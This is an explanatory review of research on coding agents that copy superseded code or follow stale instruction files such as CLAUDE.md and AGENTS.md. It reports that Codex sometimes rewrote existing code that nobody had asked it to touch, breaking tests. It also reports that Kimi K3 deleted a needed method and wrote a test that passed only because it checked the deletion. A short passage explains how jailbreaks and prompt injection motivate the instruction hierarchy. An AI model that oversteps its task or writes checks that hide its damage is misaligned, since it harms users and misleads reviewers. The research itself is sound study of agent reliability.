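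Copying also depended on which files held the pattern. When a single local file used string IDs, Sonnet copied them in 1 of 15 runs if that file was the endpoint for creating tasks, 3 of 15 if it was the one for updating tasks, and 10 of 15 if it was the one for listing them. Sonnet copied the field-name pattern in 11 of 15 runs when only the list endpoint used it, but never when only the other two did. Moving two string-ID examples to different files raised GPT-6 Sol's copying from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus.

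The list endpoint may influence the agent so much because listing tasks is the closest match to returning a single task, but Zhu and colleagues did not test why. Their local files also concern the same kind of data as the new code and sit closer to it than the sibling files do, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. In either case, how often an old pattern occurs in a repository is a poor predictor of whether an agent will copy it, because one old file could matter a great deal if it is the obvious model for the next task.

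### Rules against examples

Zhu and colleagues tested what can overcome the influence of existing code. They made all six endpoints conflict with a target pattern, then tried to steer the agents towards it. They tested two details, the ID format and the response wrapper, with Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol. A run counted as a success only if the code passed the hidden tests and used the target pattern.

| Guidance in the task description | Successful runs out of 60 |
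|---|---:|
| None | 0 |
| A code example of the target | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| A rule and an example | 60 |

The code example worked every time for GPT-6 Sol. For Sonnet, it worked in 8 of 15 runs on the response wrapper and in none of 15 on string IDs. Yet Sonnet had copied string IDs from a single local file more readily than any other agent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents treat a bare example as one more precedent to weigh against the six already in the repository.

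The written rule named the target format and also said that the instruction "takes precedence over" the format in existing handlers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain request for string IDs would have worked as well. The researchers also didn't test a warning about one particular file, such as "production never ran migration 0014", which would be the natural remedy in the constructed example.

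In a separate set of runs, the rule worked in all 60 cases when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A team can therefore write once, in one of those files, that new code should not follow the old pattern, provided someone keeps the file up to date.

### Results in open-source projects

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source web applications written in Python, Go and TypeScript. The agents had no guidance about the detail being studied, though the paper does not explicitly say that the general request to follow conventions had been removed.

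For error handling, the researchers rewrote the existing local and sibling code so that the two either agreed or conflicted. The agents' code passed the tests in 948 of 960 runs, and all 945 solutions that the researchers could classify followed the local pattern, whether or not the sibling code agreed with it.

Results for the response wrapper were more mixed. Agents followed the local pattern in 355 of 417 working solutions, or 85%, but in 207 of those 355 the local code returned a plain object, which agents do by default. When the local code used the wrapper, agents adopted it in 148 of 210 runs, or 70%. Sonnet accounted for most of the exceptions. It used the wrapper in all 15 runs in one of the Python projects and all 30 in the TypeScript project, but in none of 30 in the Go project, where GPT-6 Sol used it every time. Local code therefore strongly influences a coding agent, but the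 agent sometimes keeps to its default.

A rule in the instruction file worked here too. When the local code used plain responses throughout, the rule raised successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

The choices in this study were harmless. Both versions of each detail worked, so the agents had no reason to distrust either. Superseded code that no longer works might fail a test or contradict something else the agent reads, and the agent could then correct itself. In the migration example, though, every check available in the repository was consistent with the old file, so the agent was in much the same position as the agents in this study.

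### Agents seldom remove old code unless asked

Old code can mislead an agent only while it remains in the repository, and agents are not good at removing it. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 200 clean-up tasks from 34 popular Python projects. They put code that developers had deleted back into a later version and kept the cases where this broke passing tests. The average task had about 257 superseded lines across 16 files. The agents had to find and remove these lines without damaging anything the project still needed.

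The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all tests in 23% of tasks. It deleted an average of 76% of the old lines. The tasks were harder than ordinary work in one respect, because Yuan and colleagues removed the version history, which an agent could otherwise search for signs that the project's developers had dropped a function. Several of the other models also often hit the 60-minute time limit.

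In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built on superseded code in Jedi, a code-completion library for Python. The old code included a method for saving an object's state. The correct solution was to delete this method, but DeepSeek kept it and wrote another to restore the saved state. An agent that assumes everything in the repository belongs there could easily mistake what remains of an abandoned feature for an unfinished one.

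The researchers then asked three models in general terms to repair the project, without mentioning cleanup. The table shows the results on a 40-task subset.

| Model | Old lines deleted, clean-up requested | Old lines deleted, repair requested | Broken test files repaired, clean-up requested | Broken test files repaired, repair requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
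| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Any run that broke a previously working test file gets a repair score of zero. The models repaired about as much as they had when the researchers asked for a clean-up, but they left 63% to 78% of the superseded lines in place. Here the old code was breaking tests. An agent has even less reason to remove old code that does no visible harm, like migration 0014, and the next agent that looks for an example will still find it.

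Leaving superseded code in place is not always a mistake. Across the 113 tasks where some tests passed at the start, the seven models broke at least one working test file in 115 of 791 runs. In a task from the project explainshell, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version needed, then wrote its own test, which passed because it checked only that the method was gone. Before deleting code, an agent has to make sure nothing depends on it, which usually takes more work than copying it.

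### Wrong evidence and missing evidence

Some coding tools help the agent find relevant code by keeping an index of the repository, retrieving passages that resemble the current task and adding them to the prompt. If the project has changed since the tool built the index, the retrieved passages may come from an earlier version of the code.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested what a model does with such a passage. They collected 17 cases from the history of five Python libraries. In each case, a commit (a recorded change to the code) had altered the arguments that a helper function takes, and the model had to complete a short piece of code that calls the function. Depending on the condition, the prompt contained the current version of the function, the version from just before the change, both or neither, and it never indicated which version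 was current. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4.1 mini, both much weaker than the models in today's coding agents.

| Code in the prompt | Qwen: correct call | Qwen: stale call | GPT-4.1 mini: correct call | GPT-4.1 mini: stale call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current version | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Old version | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining outputs in each row matched neither version of the function. When both versions were in the prompt, Qwen made 4 stale calls and GPT-4.1 mini made 5, whichever version came first. Adding the current code prevented most of the stale calls, but about a quarter of the outputs still used the old version.

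The models made about as few correct calls with the old version of the function (0 and 1) as with no version at all (1 and 1). But with the old version, they usually wrote a call that would have been correct before the change, whereas with no version they usually wrote something that matched neither the old function nor the new one. In 22 of the 28 stale outputs, the model left out an argument that the function had since gained, and in 5 others it kept one that the function had lost.

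This difference matters more for an agent than for a model that completes a single function. An agent that lacks information has a reason to search for it, and even a failed search is informative, but an agent that has found a plausible definition has no reason to keep looking. The code it writes also looks normal to a reviewer because it follows a design the project once used. A missing argument causes an error as soon as the code runs. But if a function keeps its arguments and changes what it does with them, a call based on the old version may run without an error and return the wrong result.

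The size of the effect in this study probably doesn't carry over to current agents. Weng and colleagues told the models to use the retrieved code, and they describe the result as an upper bound. In their pilot tests, strong models tended to ignore misleading passages when the task named the intended interface. An agent can also open the current file, which the models in the study could not do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, adds that stale code is unusually direct in misleading a model when a function's arguments have changed, because the old code shows exactly how to write the wrong call. The guide still treats a stale search result as an active hazard, not just a failed search.

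### Outdated indexes and changing files

Many search indexes store an embedding of each function, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare these lists with the query. If a developer rewrites a function but the index keeps the old embedding, a search for what the function used to do may still return it, and a search for what it does now may miss it. This can happen even if the tool shows the current text of the functions it finds. Updating every embedding after every change takes time and money, so tools have to decide which changes matter. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (2026) notes that code search benchmarks generally use a fixed snapshot of a repository and therefore don't test this decision.

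An agent that searches the files on disk avoids the index problem, but what it has read can still become outdated while it works. *SWE-Shift* (2026) paused agents partway through a task, changed something relevant in the workspace, and compared the result with a run that continued from the same point without the change. Across 17 combinations of model and software, agents that succeeded without the change often failed with it. Some relied on evidence that was no longer valid, and the task's original tests could miss such failures.

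Rereading the current code would help in both situations, but agents may do less of it as a project goes on. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of requests in the same repository. They read an average of 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request, but only 35.4% for the fifth. An agent that reads a third of the relevant code may miss the newer version of something it is about to copy.

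### Misleading comments

Comments are especially easy to leave out of date, because the program runs the same whether they are true or false. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted false comments into short programs and asked 17 models to predict each program's output. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. It fell almost as much, by 13.3 points, when the false statements were messages for the program to print, which no programmer would take for documentation.

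These were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had to answer without working through the program first. Letting them reason step by step reduced the damage. Three early reasoning models were less affected by most of the changes, but used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. Current coding agents reason before they edit and can run the code, so a false comment about what a function returns should mislead them less often. Running the code helps less when the comment is about something the code doesn't show, such as the reason for a rule or a plan for later.

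*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested how comments affect the code a model writes. A stronger model wrote comments outlining a solution, and the researchers placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. Correct comments helped the weaker model solve more problems. The researchers then introduced one error into each correct set of comments, such as the wrong algorithm name, while keeping its length and tone. The benefit disappeared, although most of the lines were still true.

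*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models trained to repair faulty code. Comments that described the faulty version did not help the models and sometimes hindered them, because the comments presented the bug as intended behaviour. In one case, the model's repair was wrong when the comment included a phrase about the function catching exceptions, and correct after the researchers removed that phrase.

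A stale comment can also lead a model to add something that was never in the program. *Coding Copilots*, an article by the developer mikebesso that is still marked as a draft, describes a team that used an AI tool to rewrite an old PowerShell script in SQL. A comment in the script said to calculate an adjustment factor later. Its author had long since done so but had never deleted the comment. The SQL version multiplied by 11.67, a number that appeared nowhere in the original code. The tool apparently took the comment for unfinished work and made up a value. This explanation is mikebesso's own reconstruction, but it fits the evidence. The error did not reach production because a developer on the new team asked what the number was for.

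## Why does an agent follow an instruction file that the code contradicts?

Like a comment, an instruction file can go out of date, but it is in the context of every session. If it tells the agent to report progress with `print` while every module uses `logging`, the agent will usually write `print`, even if it has read the modules and noticed the difference. A wrong convention is harder to notice than a wrong path or command, which tends to fail as soon as the agent tries it, because code that follows the wrong convention often still runs.

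### Forty projects with a contradicting file

Xu and Wu measured this with 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request that described only what a new feature should do. To build the feature, the agent had to make four or five choices, each between two conventions such as `print` and `logging`. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the code used one convention in some projects and the other convention in others, so a model's own preference could not produce the result.

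Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol worked on every project four times, twice with an extra sentence about which source takes precedence and twice without, for a total of 320 runs.

| Outcome | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
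| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither.

Claude Code usually followed the file even when it noticed the conflict. In the 79 runs where it named the conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. Claude Code followed the file more often than not except in choices about money and configuration, where it did so less than half the time. It is unclear why these two differ.

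Codex usually followed the file without comment, but in 20 runs it also changed the existing code to match. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, 17 of the 20 runs failed them. In the kanbanlite project, Codex replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain strings, as AGENTS.md specified, and the tests could no longer import it. Any other code that imported the enumeration would also break. A failed test doesn't always mean that the new version is wrong, since a team deliberately converting its code would update such tests too, but here the user had asked only for a feature.

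### One sentence about precedence

The extra sentence went into the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all their projects. It told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever they conflict with the documentation, and to list each conflict in its final reply. With the sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

The stale line was unchanged and in the same position. Without the sentence, the agent has an instruction to use `print` and some code that happens to use `logging`. The sentence is an instruction for handling that disagreement, so the agent can follow the code and still do what the user asked, without the user having to find the stale line first. Other lines in the project's file, such as build commands, keep their effect because no code contradicts them.

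The sentence also asks for a report, so it is unsurprising that Codex went from naming the conflict in 2 runs to naming it in all 80. Xu and Wu did not test the two halves of the sentence separately. Some of the improvement could come from the request to list disagreements, which may have made the agents compare the sources more carefully.

### A wrong standard against no standard

Mohammadi and colleagues had earlier found the same behaviour with a written standard of ten engineering rules. The existing modules in their workspace contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. The agents followed the standard on every decision where it conflicted with the code, in 39 trials covering three models in one harness and another agent in a second.

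In some of these trials the standard described good practice and the existing code was poor, while in others the standard was poor and the code was good. Given a poor standard, the agents calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, and recorded times without a time zone, even though the existing code did neither. This rules out the possibility that the models were simply writing sensible code.

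A further experiment measured what a bad standard costs compared with having none. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Written in the better form |
|---|---:|---:|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Code that showed the better form, no standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| The same code, with a standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

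Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it. But deletion only raised the figure from 0% to 33%, far below the near-total copying that Zhu and colleagues saw. The difference may be because Zhu and colleagues asked their agents to follow existing conventions, or because their existing endpoints closely resembled the new one. A team that deletes a bad rule should therefore probably also write down the right one, since the agent may not infer it from the code.

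### The instruction hierarchy

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of messages by source that developers train models to apply when instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024). System messages come first, then user messages, then text returned by tools. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) also places the conversation history between the user's message and tool output.

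The ranking exists for security. In a jailbreak, a user tries to override the safety rules in the system message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a README file. If a coding agent ranked that text equal to the user's request, anyone who could edit it could direct the agent. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) applies the ranking to ordinary information too, so the model may use what a tool returns only where it doesn't conflict with a higher instruction.

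According to Xu and Wu, the agent follows the stale rule over the code that contradicts it because the rule arrives in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output. Claude Code also introduces the file with a notice that the file's instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", but that notice can't be essential, because Codex adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often.

One difficulty with this account is that the hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a line of code isn't an instruction to the agent. A call to `logger.info` makes the program write to a log, but it isn't an instruction for the next programmer to do the same. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* distinguishes between the instructions in a message and the information it carries, and notes that the same message can change from one to the other. In its example, an email is information in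 one conversation and an implied request to share project details in another.

Existing code can also become an instruction. If a user writes "follow the conventions of the existing code", every module shows what the user wants. Without that request, the modules are only information. An agent with a stale CLAUDE.md then has the file as its only instruction, so it might follow it even if nobody had trained it to give some messages priority over others.

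### Does message role explain the result?

Xu and Wu predicted from their account that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the added sentence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but they would also hold if agents simply followed written instructions, whatever kind of message contained them. The added sentence is itself an instruction, and it sat in the same user message as the project's file. Its success shows that agents obey a statement about precedence, but not that they had followed the stale file because of its role.

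The appendices of Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that role isn't the whole explanation. Their standard was in a workspace file called STYLE.md, which neither Claude Code nor Codex loads automatically, as they do CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md respectively. In a discarded version of the no-standard condition, every task still told the agent to reread the missing standard, which implies that agents normally read it by opening the file. If so, the standard and the code both reached the agents as tool output, with the same role, and the agents still followed the standard every time.

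This is an inference, because the paper doesn't specify the role of each message. The instruction to reread the standard also makes the result harder to interpret, since an agent told to reread a document before each task can reasonably assume that it should comply with it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, form (prose or code) or reading order made the difference.

Some evidence suggests that an agent follows the file because of its form, as written statements rather than code. In the task descriptions of Zhu and colleagues, a written rule prevailed over a code example with the same role, though only the rule claimed precedence over existing code. Lam and colleagues report an older case in which GPT-4o received code and a false comment in the same prompt. The model traced the program correctly, step by step, but then contradicted its own reasoning by accepting the comment's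 claim that one of the steps had no effect.

Order can't be the whole explanation either. In Xu and Wu's runs, the agents read the instruction file before the code, so they weren't following whatever they had read last. They could have favoured what they read first, but the added sentence reversed their choices without changing that order.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, compared several places where a coding agent finds instructions. In a pilot with nine models, they put two incompatible rules in different places, such as the system prompt and the project's instruction file, and swapped the rules in half of the runs. Of 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. They then estimated a strength *s* for each place, such that the probability of a rule in place *i* beating a rule in place *j* is

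P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The strengths were 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the user's request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions). By this formula, when a rule in the project file conflicts with one in a tool description, the agent follows the project file about 76% of the time. When the conflicting rule is in a skill description, it follows the project file about 87% of the time.

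Xu and Wu cite this pilot study as evidence that coding agents apply the hierarchy in practice, but it supports a weaker claim. The hierarchy requires the system prompt to override the user's request, which did not happen in the study, and only six of the nine models individually showed the overall ordering. The study also used tool descriptions, which explain a tool to the model before it is used, rather than tool output, so it did not measure how models rank text that they read from a file.

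Putting an instruction in the system message can even make a model less likely to follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as different output formats. The two constraints were either in separate system and user messages or together in the user message. Three models followed the system message more often than the same-message results predicted, three followed it less often, and two showed no effect. Several of these models are small or old, but the spread means that the effect of message role in one model can't be assumed in another.

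### An experiment to separate role, wording and order

Xu and Wu's projects could be used for a direct test. Researchers would give each agent a written rule and some code that contradicts it, and vary the type of message that contains each. To present text as tool output, the harness could insert a completed file read into the history. The rest of the prompt should not mention the rule or the code, because asking the agent to read or obey one would give it extra authority.

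| Written rule arrives in | Code arrives in | Prediction if role decides | Prediction if wording decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | Tool output | Agent follows the rule | Agent follows the rule |
| Tool output | User message | Agent follows the code | Agent follows the rule |
| User message | User message | No preference from role | Agent follows the rule |
| Tool output | Tool output | No preference from role | Agent follows the rule |

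Existing results come mostly from the top row, where the two explanations predict the same choice. Mohammadi and colleagues probably tested the bottom row, but with tasks that pointed to the standard. Putting the rule in tool output and the code in a user message would be most informative, because the two explanations then predict opposite choices.

Every arrangement should run once with the rule first and once with the code first. If order determines which one the agent follows, its choice will change when the order is reversed. With 40 projects and two agents, the four arrangements and two orders need 640 runs, twice as many as the original study. Further runs could test two conflicting written rules, one in a user message and one in tool output, to measure the effect of message role with the wording held constant. Adding a line that tells the agent to consult the rule's file would then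 show how much more often the agent follows the rule when directed to it.

### How wording affects compliance

Agents don't follow every rule in an instruction file, and phrasing makes a large difference. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks from ten repositories. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. The researchers worded the rule four ways and ran each version three times per task. They counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

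| Agent | Direct command | Command with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify…" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The first three agents followed the conditional version less often than either the direct command or the command with a reason. The fourth almost never followed any version. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to miss because the agent first has to judge whether the condition applies. They tested only one sentence of each type, so part of the difference may come from the wording of those sentences.

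The precedence sentence in Xu and Wu's experiment is conditional too, since it begins with "When", yet the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, so a conditional rule can work. A direct version might work better, but neither study tested one, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

Agents fail to follow some instructions however they receive them. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an evaluation in which four models never complied with project rules that required them to reject a contribution, even when the prompt contained the exact text of the rules. Unlike writing `print`, obeying such a rule prevents the agent from finishing its task.

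Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on what the model would have done without it. In Huang and colleagues' main test, twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that opposed their unprompted behaviour. Every model did worse on the opposing rules, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Most of these verdicts came from a language model judge, and a different judge agreed with only 62.1% of a small sample. The gap was larger, at 13.1 points, among the rules that software could check without a judge. An agent should therefore follow a stale rule most reliably when the rule matches the model's own habits.

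### How location affects compliance

A rule's position within a loaded file seems to matter little. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a similar marker comment in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly on Sonnet 4.6. The comment appeared in 67.7% of functions when the rule was near the top of a 250-line file and in 61.8% when the rule was on the last line, a difference that could be due to chance. File length had no detectable effect either, with rates between 60.0% and 67.7% for files of 25 to 500 lines.

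A contradicting instruction in a second file, not to put such comments inside functions, made no difference either. Compliance was 64.1% with it and 63.7% without it. Xu and Wu's sentence also opposed a line in CLAUDE.md but had a different result. One likely reason is that it specified which source takes precedence, while McMillan's second file only added an opposing rule.

The task affected compliance much more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 45.1% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar and 71.3% when it built a new dashboard. The sidebar's functions had no marker comments, so the agent may have followed their example instead of the rule. But this was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, and it could have been harder for other reasons.

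A rule's location matters most when it determines whether the agent sees the rule at all. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with policies on AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. That count excludes AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. An outdated paragraph in AGENTS.md is therefore likely to influence far more sessions than one in a contributor guide that agents seldom open.

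### When the file is right

A team sometimes writes a rule because it wants to change the code. When it first decides to replace `print` with `logging`, every existing module contradicts the new rule, and most may still do so months later. An agent that copies the existing code's style during that time creates more code to convert. The instruction file is also where the team is supposed to state its wishes, so an agent that ignored it whenever the code differed would be hard to direct.

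Xu and Wu's projects would look the same if their teams had just adopted the rules and not yet converted any code. The files were stale because the researchers defined them that way, and the agents had no clear way to know. In a project still being converted, the precedence sentence would be harmful because it tells the agent to keep writing the old pattern. It would counteract the kind of written rule that stopped agents from copying old code in the previous section's experiments. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file, not the code, was outdated.

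Models should probably treat rules and descriptions differently. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule to follow, whereas "we use `print` for progress messages" is a description that the agent can check against the code. But developers often phrase descriptions as commands. A developer who writes "Use `print` for progress messages" might be describing an old habit or setting a new policy.

Instruction files mix rules with descriptions and seldom explain which is which. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the files of popular GitHub projects with the help of language models. In an average project, 52.6% of statements were rules and 29.8% descriptions, and 74.0% of directives came without a reason. A few more words would often resolve the ambiguity, for example "we are replacing `print` with `logging`, so use `logging` in new code even where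 the module still uses `print`".

How often the file, rather than the code, is out of date probably varies between projects. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after committing them. In Zarzycki's sample, developers had edited the instructions at least once in 81.8% of projects, but an edit to one line doesn't mean that anybody checked the others. Version history can help show which source is outdated in a particular case. A two-year-old rule is probably stale if the team converted the modules last month. If the team added the rule last month and the modules are two years old, the rule more likely describes a change the team still plans to make.

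In the experiment, Claude Code usually followed the file in new code, left the existing code alone and reported the conflict. This is a reasonable compromise when an agent can't tell which source is current. If the file is right, the new code is already what the team wants, and if the file is stale, the reviewer knows to correct both the new code and the file. Codex usually followed the file without mentioning the conflict, so the reviewer has to discover it.

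## What does a stale instruction cost when the task still succeeds?

An outdated path or command usually adds work without leaving a trace in the finished code. The agent tries it, gets an error, finds the right one some other way and delivers a working fix. It repeats this extra work in every session that uses the instruction. A reviewer can find the effect of an outdated convention, by contrast, because it remains in the code.

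### How common stale instruction files are

The 23.0% figure that Xu and Wu cite comes from *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The study ran an existing documentation checker, DOCER, on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. DOCER extracts everything in a file that looks like a code name, such as a function, a constant or a path. It then searches the source code for each name at two commits, the one that first added the instruction file and the latest one. A name counts as stale if it appears in the code at the earlier commit but not at the latest.

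Of 18,048 names that the code had originally contained, 230 (1.3%) were gone. They came from 82 repositories (23.0%), and the median affected repository had one missing name. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 by hand and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms (often ordinary English words that had once appeared in the source) and 6 unclear. If each affected repository had a single flagged name, counting only genuine cases would lower the 23.0% to about 15%.

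But DOCER also misses a lot. It doesn't check names that developers added to the instruction file in later edits, because those names weren't in the code at the first commit. It can't check conventions or descriptions of how the system works, and it doesn't flag a reference to a function that still exists but now does something else. Treude and Baltes treat their result as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

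A simpler check gives a much higher number. In October 2026, Gholinejad, in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, tested whether the paths named in instruction files exist in 452 of the most-starred GitHub projects. Of the 269 files that named any paths, between 61% and 71% named at least one that didn't exist, depending on what counted as a path. Some of these missing paths are not errors, since a file may name a folder that the build creates or that the team has only planned. Files that had gone unedited through more commits did not have more missing paths, which is surprising if the main cause is code changing while the instructions stay the same.

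*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found AI configuration in 217 of them. The 73.8% figure is the share of configuration files that developers committed once and never changed. These files include tool settings and reusable commands as well as instructions. The observation period lasted about 14 months, so some files had little time to change, and a file that nobody has edited may still be correct.

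Other counts of unedited files vary. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58.5% of 6,145 configuration files had a single commit, but two thirds of the files were less than six months old. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found only one recorded change for 40.4% of files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that about a quarter of roughly 100 files were unedited, though the projects containing them had all received later commits.

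Editing an instruction file doesn't necessarily remove its stale instructions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed instruction files in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions more than tripled over a file's life. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why somebody added it, and the files rarely record that.

Projects with several instruction files also have to keep them consistent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from files in the same repository, and 16.1% of the pairs contained different guidance. In the location-tracking application Dawarich, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Such differences can be deliberate, or they can arise when a team updates one file and forgets the other.

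### Three stale lines in 732 runs

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested how stale lines affect an agent, using three real lines from active open-source projects. Each line named a path that was correct until a commit moved the code. The lines had remained through 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files.

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the line gave the command for running one group of tests.
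- In aghub, a project written in Rust, it was part of a procedure for adding a component, and placed the new code in a folder that no longer existed.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it named the file that contained a particular interface.

The researchers created 22 tasks by planting small bugs that the projects' own tests could detect. Half of the bug reports named the faulty function, and the rest described only the general area. Each task ran with three versions of the instruction file, in which the line was stale, corrected or removed. The agent was Claude Code with either Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. With five to seven repeats, this came to 732 runs.

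| Stale line | Used old path: line stale | Used old path: line corrected | Used old path: line removed | Fixed bug: line stale | Fixed bug: line corrected | Fixed bug: line removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

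Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line and 240 of 244 with the corrected one, so the stale lines did no harm by this measure.

### Why the task decided whether agents used the line

Agents used a stale line when the task required what the line described and they had no better starting point. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests that the stale command named, so nearly every run reached the point where the command applied. Sonnet copied the full command in 35 of its 40 runs.

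The aghub line gave an old folder as the location of the code for "agent descriptors". When a bug report said only that some descriptor behaviour was wrong, the models went to that folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, they went there in 16 of 40. Haiku usually searched for the function by name, but Sonnet looked in the old folder in 12 of its 20 runs, even though the report also named the module that now contained the function.

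In cog, the bugs were in the same package as the file named by the stale line, but no fix required that file. Agents found the right file within two calls and never went to the outdated location. Mehtiyev and colleagues included this case as a deliberate contrast. It shows that a wrong line can be in the context of every session without diverting an agent whose work doesn't involve it, though a task that did need the file might have gone differently. Each type of line also came from only one project, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the type from the effects of the project and its tasks.

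Agents used an old path in 133 runs but cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of them. Someone reading the other transcripts would see an agent look in a folder that doesn't exist, with no indication of why.

### A test command that ran no tests

The pyflow file told agents to run `pytest tests/ifds`. pytest is a program that finds and runs Python tests, and developers had moved this group to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. A typical check went wrong as follows:

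1. The agent fixes the bug and runs the documented command. To keep the output short, it pipes the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last few lines.
2. pytest can't find the folder. It prints a message to that effect, runs no tests and exits with an error code. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, it returns 0 only if it collected tests and all of them passed. It has separate codes for a faulty command line and for a run that collected no tests.
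3. `tail` prints the message and finishes normally, so its own exit code is 0.
4. The shell reports 0 for the whole line. GNU's *Pipelines*, part of the manual for the Bash shell, explains that a chain of commands returns the exit code of the last one unless the user has switched on an option called `pipefail`.
5. Claude Code receives a 0 and records the call as successful.

The error message is usually still in the output, so the agent can notice that nothing ran. In one example from the study, Sonnet needed two more attempts to get a real test run and made six tool calls in total, compared with four with the corrected line and five with no line.

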